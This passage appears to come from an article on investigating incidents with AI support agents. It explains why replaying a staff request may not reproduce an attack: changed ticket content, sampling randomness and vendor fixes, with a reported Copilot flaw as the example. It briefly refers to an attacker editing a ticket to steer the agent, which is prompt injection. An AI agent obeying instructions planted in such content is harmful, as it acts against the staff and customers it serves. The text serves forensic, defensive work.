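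The investigator may want to confirm the cause by giving the agent the staff member's original request again. But that request, "Answer ticket 5512", is only a small part of what the model received. If the attacker has since edited the ticket or an order has changed, the same request produces a different context.

Randomness adds to the difference. A model usually calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one partly by chance. A different choice early on can lead to a different tool call, which returns different data for the next step. Suppose a task involves eight decisions and the agent has a 90% chance of repeating each one. The chance that it repeats all eight is

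0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

Some software can turn off the random choice, but that doesn't bring back old data or an old version of the model.

The system can also change during the investigation. Korman reported the Copilot flaw on 4 July, and Microsoft's status page showed on 7 July that the company was reproducing the problem. When Korman returned on 10 July to collect more evidence, Copilot already behaved differently. Anyone who first tried the request that day might have concluded that the report was wrong.

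The investigator doesn't need the model to repeat the attack to establish what it did, because the recorded calls and results already show that.
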